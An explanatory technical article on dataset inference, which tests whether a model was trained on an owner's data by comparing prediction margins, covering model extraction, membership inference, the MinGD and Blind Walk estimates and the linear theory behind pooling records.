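# Dataset inference: testing whether a model was trained on a given dataset from its prediction margins

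## The question dataset inference asks

Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a machine-learning model carries information from a particular dataset. The holder of the dataset submits some of its records to someone else's trained model, along with similar records from elsewhere, and looks for a systematic difference in how the model responds to the two groups. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method to detect stolen image classifiers. Other researchers have since applied it to language models, and *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adapts it to models that make predictions from tables of data.

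In a typical case, a company owns 50,000 photographs, each labelled by hand with one of ten categories. It has trained a model on them and sells access to it over the web. A competitor then releases a model for the same ten categories, and the company suspects that its photographs were used to build it. The company cannot inspect the competitor's files, but it can send photographs to the competitor's service and see the predictions it returns.

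The company is the owner, and the competitor's model is the suspect model. The private records are the photographs the owner takes from its collection for the test. The comparison records are photographs of the same kind that the competitor presumably did not train on. The suspect model is an independent model if the competitor built it using neither the owner's data nor the outputs of any model trained on that data.

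### What a classifier keeps of its training data

Both models in the example are classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "truck" or "frog". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs agree with the labels on a set of examples called the training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the test data, to measure how well the model does on inputs not used in training. The sizes in the example match those of CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs on which Maini and colleagues ran many of their experiments. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten classes, and 10,000 test images.

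Any photograph can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, and the surface where the predicted label changes is the decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training points. Test photographs are not used in training, so on average they lie somewhat closer to a boundary.

This difference is a mild form of memorisation, in which the model retains something about particular training records beyond the pattern they share with similar records. Dataset inference depends on it. The owner estimates how far its records lie from the suspect model's boundaries and pools the estimates, because the difference is usually too small to detect from a single record. Maini and colleagues also found it in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark orders of magnitude larger than CIFAR-10, although it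 might be expected to vanish in models trained on very large collections.

### How the data can reach another model

A competitor can benefit from the photographs without having a copy of them. Maini and colleagues classify copiers by whether they have access to the data, have access to the model itself, or can only send queries to the model.

A copier who has the data, perhaps through an insider, can train a new model from scratch with a different architecture to disguise its origin. A copier who can also query the owner's model can instead use distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Engineers devised distillation to compress large models into small ones. It appeals to a copier because learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student's predictions away from those of a model trained on the original labels.

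A copier may have a model's weights but none of the photographs it was trained on, for example when the owner publishes the model for academic use but forbids commercial use. The obvious option is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on other data. A more elaborate option is data-free distillation, in which the copier generates synthetic images and trains a second model, the student, on the original model's outputs for them. Maini and colleagues included this attack specifically to try to evade their own test.

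A copier who can only query a model has the same access as any paying customer. It sends in unlabelled images, collects the answers and trains its own model on the pairs. This is model extraction, or distillation without permission. (The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "model extraction" more broadly, for any attempt to learn a model's architecture or parameters.) Some services return only a label, while others return a probability for every label, which gives the copier more to learn from. Owners can do little to prevent extraction. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot point out in *Is this model mine?*, a plain-language account of their method, that legitimate customers need the same access and that a copier can spread its queries over many internet addresses.

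### Three claims that can come apart

A dataset owner who says a competitor "copied us" may mean that the competitor trained its model on the dataset, that it derived its model from the owner's model, or that its model contains information from the dataset, however it got there. Much of the literature uses the word "stolen" for all three claims without distinguishing them.

A model can be trained on an owner's dataset without being copied from the owner's model. Maini and colleagues took three pretrained ImageNet classifiers and treated one, a Wide ResNet, as the owner's model. Their test correctly flagged the other two, AlexNet and Inception V3, as trained on ImageNet. But neither was a copy of the Wide ResNet, so an owner who took the result as proof of copying would have been wrong.

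The reverse happened in an experiment with SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from Google Street View images. Maini and colleagues queried the owner's model with random noise and trained a copy on its answers. The copy classified 90.2 per cent of the real test images correctly, although it had never trained on a picture of a house number. The test flagged this model too, with a p-value (explained below) of about 0.01 from ten records. Any information the copy held about the owner's photographs had come through the owner's model. However, a copied model does not necessarily carry a trace of every dataset the owner holds. If the owner tests with photographs that its own model never trained on, even an exact copy of that model should look independent.

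A model can also gain the information in a dataset without any contact with the owner's files or the owner's model. Suppose that a publisher's articles appear in lightly edited form on other sites, and a developer trains a language model on those reprints. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, recreated this situation with news articles and the language model Pythia-2.8B. They applied a test for single records, set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of articles absent from the training data. It flagged 99.70 per cent of the absent articles that had near-copies in the training data, and flagged those without near-copies at close to the intended rate. The experiment concerned single records, but the same problem would arise with a whole archive of widely reprinted articles. If the publisher had taken the text from a news agency, the information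 would not have originated with the publisher.

Dataset inference addresses the broadest claim, which Maini and colleagues describe as the owner's private knowledge entering the model "directly or indirectly". A positive result doesn't show how the knowledge got there. An owner who wants to show that one model was derived from another needs to compare the two. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends many varied prompts to both models and checks whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models do. *Stemma* (2026) compares how two language models divide up a small set of possible decisions. Derived models often inherit this structure, and independently trained ones are less likely to reproduce it.

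### The formal definition

Maini and colleagues define dataset inference as a test that a dataset's owner runs on a suspect model *f* while revealing at most *m* records from the dataset. The owner must return either "stolen", by which the paper means that some of the owner's private knowledge went into training *f*, or "inconclusive". The probability of returning "stolen" for a model that did not use the owner's knowledge must stay below a chosen number α.

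The limit *m* exists because testing gives the competitor every photograph that the owner sends to its service. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, note that owners in healthcare or insurance must also limit disclosure to comply with data-protection law. In most of the original experiments, fewer than 50 records were enough for α = 0.01.

The number α comes from hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the suspect model is independent. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The owner fixes α in advance and returns "stolen" only when the p-value falls below it. A false positive is an independent model judged stolen, and a false negative is a model derived from the owner's data that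 is not judged stolen.

The definition caps only false positives, because these are the errors that lead to lawsuits against honest developers. The cap alone would allow a useless procedure that always answered "inconclusive", so Maini and colleagues add an experiment that rewards detection. A coin toss decides whether the suspect model is drawn from models trained on the owner's dataset or from the general population of models trained on the same kind of data. The owner succeeds only if the model came from the first group and the verdict is "stolen".

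People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and Maini and colleagues do so in *Is this model mine?*. This is the first of 25 misreadings listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the competitor is guilty with 99 per cent probability, because it is calculated on the assumption that the competitor is innocent. Greenland and colleagues add that a small p-value counts against all the assumptions behind the test taken together and does not show which of them failed. In dataset inference, one of these assumptions is that an independent model would treat private and comparison records alike. If the owner's photographs are sharper or easier to recognise, an honest competitor's model can produce a tiny p-value. Szyller and colleagues showed that independent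 models have failed the test.

The null hypothesis must specify whether "not trained on this data" covers models trained on near-copies of it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a thought experiment in which the developer has collected the disputed data along with everything else and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. Under the null hypothesis, the developer deleted the data but left any near-copies in place. The false positive rate is the share of training runs under that hypothesis that the test would flag. Nobody outside the company can repeat the training of a large commercial model to measure this share, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone can bound it for such models. The 2021 definition says the owner can "conclusively prove" its case. The evidence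 better supports the more cautious wording in *idSCD* (2026), which presents another method for identifying training datasets and describes such results as statistical evidence that falls short of definitive proof.

### Why no model is ever found innocent

A large p-value shows only that the responses would be unsurprising from an independent model. They may be equally unsurprising from a copy that retains a weak trace, or from a plain copy that the owner tested with too few records. In one of the original experiments, Maini and colleagues extracted a model from an owner's classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred classes, by querying it for probabilities. With ten private records and access to labels alone, the test gave a p-value of about 0.1, which is usually considered inconclusive. With about forty records, the p-value for the same model fell below 0.01, so it would have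 been wrong to conclude after ten that the model was not a copy.

Some statistical methods can support a claim of no effect. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, describes the equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses in advance the smallest difference that would matter and then tries to rule out any difference at least that large. To clear a competitor this way, an owner would have to specify the smallest trace that any copy could leave. No such minimum is known, and a copier can take steps to shrink the trace.

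Some later work nevertheless reports that a dataset was not used for training. The procedure in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on one part of the disputed dataset and measures how much its completions of the other part change. When the statistical test fails to reject the null hypothesis, the published algorithm classifies the dataset as not part of the training data, a conclusion the test does not support.

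### Membership inference and watermarking

Dataset inference grew out of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a single record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe an adversary who makes this prediction by querying the trained model. The adversary is usually an outsider trying to learn something private. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, finding out that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

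Dataset inference reverses the roles in a membership attack, because the tester already holds the data and the developer has something to hide. The tester can use many records and may decline to answer, whereas a membership attack typically has to classify each record as "in" or "out" of the training set. For very large models, that classification is often little better than a guess. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* cites several studies in which membership attacks did not significantly beat chance as training sets grew. User inference falls between testing a single record and testing a whole dataset, and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes it as asking whether a developer trained on samples from a particular person.

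Watermarking requires the owner to act before training. Usually, the owner trains its model to give prearranged answers to certain odd inputs, then later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. This requires retraining and reduces accuracy somewhat. Because the odd inputs do not resemble ordinary data, the watermark may not survive when a copier extracts the model using ordinary images. Dataset inference needs no preparation, so an owner can apply it to a model that has been on sale for years.

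Planting a random mark in the data lets its owner put a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false match, which dataset inference cannot do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later assigns the true number a higher probability than every other nine-digit number, the probability of that happening by chance is at most one in a billion, whatever else the developer trained on. This limit holds because the publisher chose the number at random. An owner who planted nothing has to get its baseline from comparison records instead.

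### What the tester can see

The tester's access to the suspect model may differ from the access the copier had to the owner's model. For example, a competitor who stole the owner's weights may let the public see only the labels its model predicts.

With the suspect model's weights, the owner can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use them to search directly for the nearest decision boundary. Maini and colleagues call this the white-box setting and expect it only where a court or another neutral arbitrator obtains both parties' models. NIST uses that term only for full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and would class a tester who knows the weights but not the training data as gray-box.

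More often the owner can only send queries. The service may return probabilities, which show how confident the model is in each answer, or only the predicted label. The black-box version of the 2021 method needs only the label. It adds growing amounts of random noise to a photograph until the label changes. Testing 100 records this way takes up to 30,000 queries.

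## The prediction margin and how it is measured

Maini and colleagues define a photograph's prediction margin as its distance from a model's decision boundaries in the space of possible images. Researchers also use "margin" to mean a difference between a model's scores.

### Scores and distances

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for a photograph *x* is *f(x)* = *w·x* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. It assigns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is *y·f(x)*, where *y* is the true label, also +1 or −1. A photograph with the true label −1 and a score of −3 has a margin of 3. If its true label were +1, the margin would be −3 and the classifier would be wrong.

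A classifier with many classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. If a photograph of a truck scores 7.1 for "truck", 5.9 for "car" and less for every other class, its margin is 1.2.

Neither number is the distance from a photograph to the decision boundary. Doubling *w* and *b* in the linear classifier doubles every margin but doesn't move the boundary. The distance is the margin divided by the length of *w*, as Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) explain in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*. This length is the same for every photograph, so within a single linear classifier, margin and distance rank photographs in the same order. In a deep network, the scores change faster in some regions than in others, so two photographs with equal score margins can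 lie at different distances from the boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) therefore treats the score difference and the input-space distance as separate definitions of the margin, along with a third that measures distance inside the network's hidden layers.

For image classifiers, dataset inference measures the prediction margin as a distance in input space, which an owner can estimate even if the service returns only labels. The exact distance is hard to compute. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) search, for each other class, for the nearest point where it ties with the predicted class, and keep the shortest distance. They needed 240 processor cores for networks trained on small images. Maini and colleagues instead used two estimates that require less computation, MinGD and Blind Walk.

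### Why training moves the boundary

The linear classifier shows how a training record gets its extra distance. In the simplest training rule, a step on the record (*x*, *y*) adds *ηyx* to the weights, where the step size *η* is a small positive number. This raises the record's margin by *η* times the squared length of *x*, which is always positive. The same step changes the margin of any other record (*x′*, *y′*) by *ηyy′*(*x·x′*), which can be positive or negative. A photograph outside the training data is affected only by steps on other photographs, which raise its margin if it resembles training photographs with the same label. Maini and colleagues calculate the average gap that this rule produces in a linear model.

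Deep networks follow a more complicated rule with a similar effect. The usual training objective keeps improving as the true class's score rises further above the others, so training continues to widen the gap after the network has learned the right label.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured the effect in a heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, which fits its training data much better than new data. Changing the label took an average shift of 1.0755 for training photographs and 0.1102 for others. For 24 classifiers trained on four datasets, they also computed a radius around each record within which the label provably stays the same. The average radius was larger for training records in 23 of the 24 classifiers, though in one of those the averages were almost equal (0.1036 against 0.1032). In the remaining classifier, it was smaller for training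 records. Overfitting widens the gap between training records and others, and some training methods shrink it.

### MinGD

An owner with the suspect model's weights can use MinGD, which looks for the smallest change that gives a photograph a chosen wrong label. For a photograph *x* and a target label *t*, it tries to solve this problem:

minimise Δ(*x*, *x* + *δ*) subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

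Here *δ* is the change to the pixels, *f* gives the predicted label and Δ is a distance. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image.

Suppose the photograph shows a frog and the target is "bird". MinGD follows the gradient in small steps that move the prediction towards "bird", stopping when the model classifies the image as "bird" or after 500 steps. The owner then records how far the altered image is from the original. This distance can be longer than the true minimum because the search stops as soon as the label changes.

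The owner runs the search with three measures of distance. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The step sizes are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. With ten target classes and three norms, each photograph has 30 distances. The ten classes include the photograph's own, for which a correctly classified image needs no change. For CIFAR-100, Maini and colleagues targeted only the ten classes the model rated most probable.

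### Blind Walk

Blind Walk needs only the model's predicted label. The owner samples random noise and adds the same noise to the photograph repeatedly, until the predicted label differs from the true one or 50 steps have passed. The total distance moved is one measurement of the margin.

The owner makes ten walks with each of three kinds of noise, which again gives 30 numbers. Uniform noise makes all pixel changes within a fixed range equally likely, Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, and Laplace noise produces more very small and very large changes than Gaussian noise. Maini and colleagues measured the uniform walks with the ℓ∞ norm, the Gaussian walks with ℓ2 and the Laplace walks with ℓ1.

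The following table works through one photograph of a frog. All of its figures are invented.

| Noise | Length of one step | Steps until the label changed, in ten walks | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 10, 8, 9, 12, 7, 9, 11, 8, 10, 9 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 9, 7, 12, 8, 10, 9, 6, 11, 9, 8 | 4.45 |
| Laplace | 20 (ℓ1) | 8, 10, 7, 9, 13, 8, 9, 10, 7, 9 | 180 |

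In the first Gaussian walk, the model answered "frog" for eight steps and "bird" at the ninth, so the distance was 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Across the ten Gaussian directions, the distance to a label change ranged from 3.0 to 6.0. The 30 walks took 272 queries. The owner keeps all 30 distances, and a small network called the confidence regressor later turns them into one score. The owner cannot tell from a mean of 4.45 alone whether the frog was in the training data, and needs to compare it with the same model's distances for many other photographs.

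### Why the method with less access often did better

Maini and colleagues compared MinGD and Blind Walk on six kinds of copied model for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, using ten private records each time. Blind Walk gave the smaller p-value in eight of the twelve cases, even though MinGD uses the model's gradients and Blind Walk does not. MinGD gave the smaller p-value in two cases, both CIFAR-100 models extracted through queries, and in the other two the p-values were equal to the nearest power of ten. For a fine-tuned copy of the CIFAR-10 model, the p-values were about 10⁻²⁷ with Blind Walk and 10⁻⁵ with MinGD.

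Maini and colleagues conjecture two reasons for this. The first is that gradient searches are prone to numerical problems. The second involves adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice but which a model gets wrong. Attackers can make them from training photographs as easily as from others. Training may push the main boundary away from a photograph but leave small pockets of wrong labels close by. MinGD finds the nearest pocket, and the distance to it is a poor measure of the surrounding region. Random walks mostly miss the pockets, so their average length reflects the region as a whole.

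The geometry of flat boundaries complicates this account, because a photograph can be very close to a boundary and still keep its label under a lot of random noise. If the nearest point of a flat boundary is a distance *r* away, a straight line at an angle *θ* to the shortest route reaches the boundary after *r*/cos *θ*. In *d* dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost at right angles to the shortest route, and the size of cos *θ* is typically around 1/√*d*, so the boundary is roughly √*d* times as far away along a random line as along the shortest one. For a CIFAR photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, this factor is about 55.

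If the boundary is flat, the random distance is just a noisy multiple of the shortest distance, so Blind Walk could not detect anything that an exact search would miss. The conjecture therefore needs boundaries that are uneven near the training records. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √*d* relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and found that it fitted several deep networks very accurately. This is some evidence against the conjecture.

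But Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that the shortest distance to the decision boundary was a better signal than random noise once they measured it well. They tried to identify individual training records of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on 2,500 images. With fewer than 300 queries per record, random noise beat their other label-only methods. With about 2,500 queries, a careful search for the nearest boundary beat random noise and matched an attack that used the model's gradients. Their classifiers were small and overfitted, so the result may not carry over to the models that Maini and colleagues tested. But it suggests that MinGD's weaker results may come from its crude search rather than from using worst-case distance.

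### Queries and records

The maximum of 30,000 queries for 100 records is 300 queries per record, or ten steps for each of the 30 walks. The 50-step cap would allow 150,000 queries, so the lower figure depends on most walks ending early. Choquette-Choo and colleagues quoted a price of about 10 US cents per 1,000 queries from one image-recognition service. At that price, the whole test would cost only 3 dollars.

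Private records are the scarcer resource, so an owner may want to reveal fewer of them and measure each one more often. Maini and colleagues found that this helps only up to a point. For most kinds of copy, ten measurements per record were enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, which would cut the number of queries by two-thirds. Beyond ten, adding a new record helped much more than measuring an old one again, even when the owner had revealed only 15 records. The pattern was less consistent for models made by data-free distillation.

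This makes sense because more walks from the same frog image reduce the error from the choice of directions, but they all start from the same place. If the image is unusually easy to recognise, a thousand walks will show that it is far from the boundary, but not whether training caused that distance.

### The same distance for single records

Blind Walk is closely related to label-only membership attacks, which use only a model's predicted labels to infer whether a record was in its training data. The simplest, the gap attack, guesses "in" when the model labels the record correctly and "out" when it does not. If half of the records are from the training data, the attack's accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the model's training and test accuracy. For a model that labels 100 per cent of its training data and 80 per cent of new data correctly, the attack would be 60 per cent accurate.

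Boundary distance improves on the gap attack because it distinguishes among records that the model labels correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 30,000 images. The gap attack was right 83.5 per cent of the time and the boundary-distance attack 88.0 per cent, almost the same as an attack that used the model's probabilities (88.1 per cent).

They also showed that a developer gains little by disguising the probabilities. On a classifier of shopping records, MemGuard, a defence that alters the probabilities a model returns but not its labels, reduced the accuracy of the probability-based attack from 86.1 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance. An attack based on random noise scored 87.4 per cent with or without the defence. If a competitor altered its model's probabilities in the same way, every Blind Walk distance would stay the same.

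Most of these attacks look for the shortest distance to the boundary, which takes many queries. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes the number of queries needed per record as their common limitation. Using too few queries can reverse the result. In an example from *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a training photograph seemed closer to the boundary than an unseen one after 500 queries (0.426 against 0.570 on a normalised scale), but farther from it after 1,000 (0.490 against 0.109). A search that accepts any wrong label can also end at a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that a standard search of this kind missed the best distance for more than half of the records, while a version that tried each class separately found it for almost all.

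Newer attacks avoid the search. In *OSLO* (2024), the attacker prepares an adversarial example for each record in advance, using other models, and then needs only one query per record. Li and colleagues move from each photograph towards the same all-white image and count the steps until the label changes, much like one Blind Walk with a fixed destination. This takes 5 to 30 queries. They then compare the distance with the distance for the same photograph in models they trained without it.

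### Records that mislead the margin

Li and colleagues make that last comparison because a record's distance depends on much besides training. A clear photograph of a truck against an empty sky may be far from any boundary in every competent model, including those that never trained on it. A blurred truck may stay close to the boundary even after training. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) finds that easy unseen records and hard training records can get similarly high membership scores, so the scores are very unreliable for telling them apart. The remedy is to compare how well the suspect model does on a record with how well typical models do. Carlini and colleagues built an attack along these lines that was ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low false-positive rates. Dataset inference relies on easy photographs being equally common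 among the private and the comparison records, so that their effect cancels out on average, rather than correcting for the difficulty of each record.

A mislabelled record causes the opposite problem. If the owner's files list a photograph of a dog as "cat", a model trained on it may learn to answer "cat", but the surrounding photographs of dogs limit how far the boundary can move. The margin can be no larger than the distance to the nearest training image with a different label, because the boundary has to pass between the two. Theunissen and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and to 10 per cent in CIFAR-10. Even when the networks had learned the wrong labels, the mislabelled images had much smaller margins than the correctly labelled ones.

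The mislabelled photograph of a dog is potentially strong evidence that the model trained on it, even though its small distance makes it look like one the model never trained on. An independent model would probably answer "dog", which doesn't match the label, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues assign wrongly classified records a distance of zero. Any positive distance would then be suspicious. Dataset inference mostly misses this clue because it compares the photograph with other photographs in the same model, not with the same photograph in other models.

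Near-duplicates make it harder to tell training records from unseen ones. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag unseen neighbours of training records as training records. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates on CIFAR-10 with the score margin. They trained classifiers with or without a particular image and measured how well an attacker could tell the difference, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For the most vulnerable images, the result was 0.55. It fell to 0.11 when the training data also contained eight slightly altered copies of the image, because the copies had already pushed the decision boundary away and adding the original had little further effect.

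Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates or very similar images in the training data, mostly other versions of the same shot. A standard network misclassified none of these CIFAR-10 test images but 5.3 per cent of the whole test set. An owner who takes comparison records from the test set will therefore include some whose margins training increased nearly as much as those of the private records. If the increase were equal, the average gap in margin between private and comparison records would shrink by about 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent on CIFAR-100, making a copied model slightly harder to detect.

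## Why many records reveal what one record hides

Training is only one of the things that affect a record's margin. Maini and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to calculate how much training adds to one record's margin. The calculation also shows why an owner can detect this increase across many records even when it is too small to distinguish from noise in any single record.

### Signal and noise

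Each record in the paper's model has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of *K* + *D* numbers. The first *K* numbers are the signal. They equal *y·u*, where *u* is a fixed list, so they determine the label exactly. The other *D* numbers are noise, drawn independently of the label and of each other from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². If the records were photographs of trucks and frogs, the signal would be what all trucks have in common, and the noise would be details such as the scratches on one truck. Records with the same label have identical signals, so anything the classifier retains about one record in particular must come from that record's noise.

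The training set has *m* records. (In the definition of dataset inference, *m* was the number of records the owner may reveal. In the linear theory it is the size of the training set.) All weights start at zero. The algorithm visits each record once and adds *y·x* to the weights, which is the simple training rule with a step size of 1. Writing *nᵢ* for the noise of record *i*, the weights end up as:

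signal weights: *w₁* = *m·u*

noise weights: *w₂* = *y₁n₁* + *y₂n₂* + … + *yₘnₘ*

The signal weights are this simple because every step adds *y·(y·u)*, which equals *u*. The noise weights are the sum of all the training records' noise, with the sign flipped for records labelled −1.

### The record inside the weights

For a new record with label *y* and noise *n*, the margin is

*y·f(x)* = *m*‖*u*‖² + *y*(*w₂·n*)

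where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The term *m*‖*u*‖² is the same for every record, whether or not the classifier trained on it. The noise term averages zero, because the new record's noise is unrelated to the weights.

For a training record *j*, the noise weights contain the record itself. Its noise term therefore splits into two parts:

*yⱼ*(*w₂·nⱼ*) = ‖*nⱼ*‖² + the sum of *yᵢyⱼ*(*nᵢ·nⱼ*) over all other training records *i*

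The contributions of the other records average zero, but ‖*nⱼ*‖² is a sum of *D* squares that each average σ², so it averages *D*σ². The margin of a training record therefore exceeds that of an unseen record by *D*σ² on average, which is Theorem 1 of Maini and colleagues.

An example with invented numbers has three training records, two noise coordinates and σ = 1. The noise weights are (1, −1) − (0.5, 2) + (−1, 0) = (−0.5, −3).

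| Training record | Label | Noise | Record's own contribution | Other records' contribution | Noise term of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | (0.5, 2) | 4.25 | 2 | 6.25 |
| 3 | +1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A record's own contribution to its margin is never negative, but the other records can raise or lower that margin. An unseen record with noise (2, 0.5) would have a noise term of −2.5 if its label were +1 and 2.5 if its label were −1. With the label −1, its margin would equal record 1's and exceed record 3's, even though the classifier never trained on it.

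The gap does not depend on this particular training rule. The noise weights divided by *m* are an average of the records' signed noise, and statisticians have studied what a published average reveals about the records behind it. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) analyses a score that measures how well a record lines up with the error in a published average. For *n* records with *d* coordinates of variance 1, the scores average about *d*/*n* for records in the data and zero for outside records. This holds for any sufficiently accurate way of computing the average, including methods that deliberately add noise. No method has access to the population's true average, so none can reliably produce errors that cancel the difference.

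### One record

Maini and colleagues give an example with *K* = 100, *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000, which they describe as roughly similar to MNIST's dimensions. They don't specify the signal, but if every number in *u* is 1 and σ is also 1, the margins average 5,000,000 for unseen records and 5,000,900 for training records. Both have a standard deviation of √(*mD*)σ², or about 6,700, so the gap is only 0.13 standard deviations and the two bell curves overlap almost completely. The classifier labels essentially every record correctly, seen or unseen, so the gap attack would reveal nothing about which records were used in training.

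With one record, an attacker does best by guessing "in" whenever the margin is above 5,000,450, halfway between the two averages. The accuracy of this rule is Φ(½√(*D*/*m*)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. In the example, the accuracy is about 0.527. The paper gives 0.526, apparently from truncating 0.5267 instead of rounding it.

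Theorem 2 instead gives the accuracy as 1 − Φ(−√(*D*/2*m*)), which would be about 0.538. The formulas differ because the theorem's proof calculates the probability that a training record has a larger margin than an unseen one when the attacker draws one of each. Comparing two such records is easier than judging a single record against a threshold. Both formulas fall towards 0.5 as *m* grows, so the theorem's conclusion still holds that, with enough training data, guessing from one margin is no better than chance.

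A cleverer attack on a single record would not help. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derive the accuracy of the best possible test for whether a record went into an average of *n* records with *d* coordinates. For a typical record, this accuracy is Φ(½√(*d*/*n*)), the same as that of the halfway threshold. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, state that in general even an attacker who knows the population exactly needs the number of dimensions to be at least comparable to the number of records. But the example has 56 records for every noise dimension.

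Experiments on language models show a similar but slower decline. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports how often several attacks score a training text above an unseen one, which is the quantity in Theorem 2's printed formula. The strongest attack's rate fell from 0.870 to 0.797 to 0.724 as the number of fine-tuning texts rose from 10,000 to 50,000 to 250,000. The rate for the simplest attack, based on how well the model predicts the text, fell from 0.583 to 0.562 to 0.542. When the rate is near 0.5, the linear theory predicts that each fivefold increase in data divides the advantage over chance by √5, or about 2.2. The simplest attack's advantage shrank by factors of only 1.3 and 1.5. Larger training sets therefore seem to hide individual records more slowly than the linear model predicts.

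### The whole dataset

An owner can compute the mean margin of all *m* private records and subtract the mean margin of *m* comparison records from the same population. The common term *m*‖*u*‖² cancels, so the owner doesn't need to know how large margins usually are. The expected difference is *D*σ² if the suspect model trained on the private records, and zero if it trained on *m* other records from the same population.

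Averaging shrinks the noise but doesn't change the gap. In the example, a single margin has a standard deviation of about 6,700. Dividing by √50,000 gives a standard deviation of 30 for each mean, and the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of about 42. The gap of 900 is therefore 21 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for a single record.

Theorem 3 puts the threshold halfway, at *D*σ²/2, and gives the probability of a correct verdict as

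1 − Φ(−√*D*/(2√2))

For *D* = 900, the threshold is 10.6 standard deviations from either mean, and the probability of error is about 10⁻²⁶. This probability does not depend on the size of the training set, because a larger set makes each margin noisier by a factor of √*m* but also gives the owner more records to average, which reduces the noise by the same factor.

Pooling has a similar effect on real models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 on documents it had seen once in training. With false positives set at 1 per cent, the study identified only 3.8 per cent of individual documents. When it pooled the same scores across a collection of 13 documents, each matched with a comparison document, it identified the collection 80 per cent of the time. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) also reports that pooling scores works better with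 more texts.

### The weights that all records share

The *m* training margins are not independent, because they all use the same noise weights *w₂*, but the proof of Theorem 3 treats them as independent when it divides the variance of their average by *m*. Each noise term is *w₂* multiplied by one record's signed noise, and the signed noise of all training records adds up to *w₂*. The noise terms therefore add up to ‖*w₂*‖², and their mean is exactly ‖*w₂*‖²/*m*. In the three-record example, the noise terms add up to 9.25, which equals (−0.5)² + (−3)².

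Each of the *D* noise weights is a sum of *m* independent draws, so it follows a bell curve with variance *m*σ². The term ‖*w₂*‖²/*m* therefore has mean *D*σ², as Theorem 1 requires, and variance 2*D*σ⁴, but the proof assumes a variance of only *D*σ⁴. The comparison records' mean adds another *D*σ⁴ and is uncorrelated with this term, so the variance of the difference is 3*D*σ⁴, not 2*D*σ⁴, for a model trained on the owner's data. For an independent model, 2*D*σ⁴ is correct.

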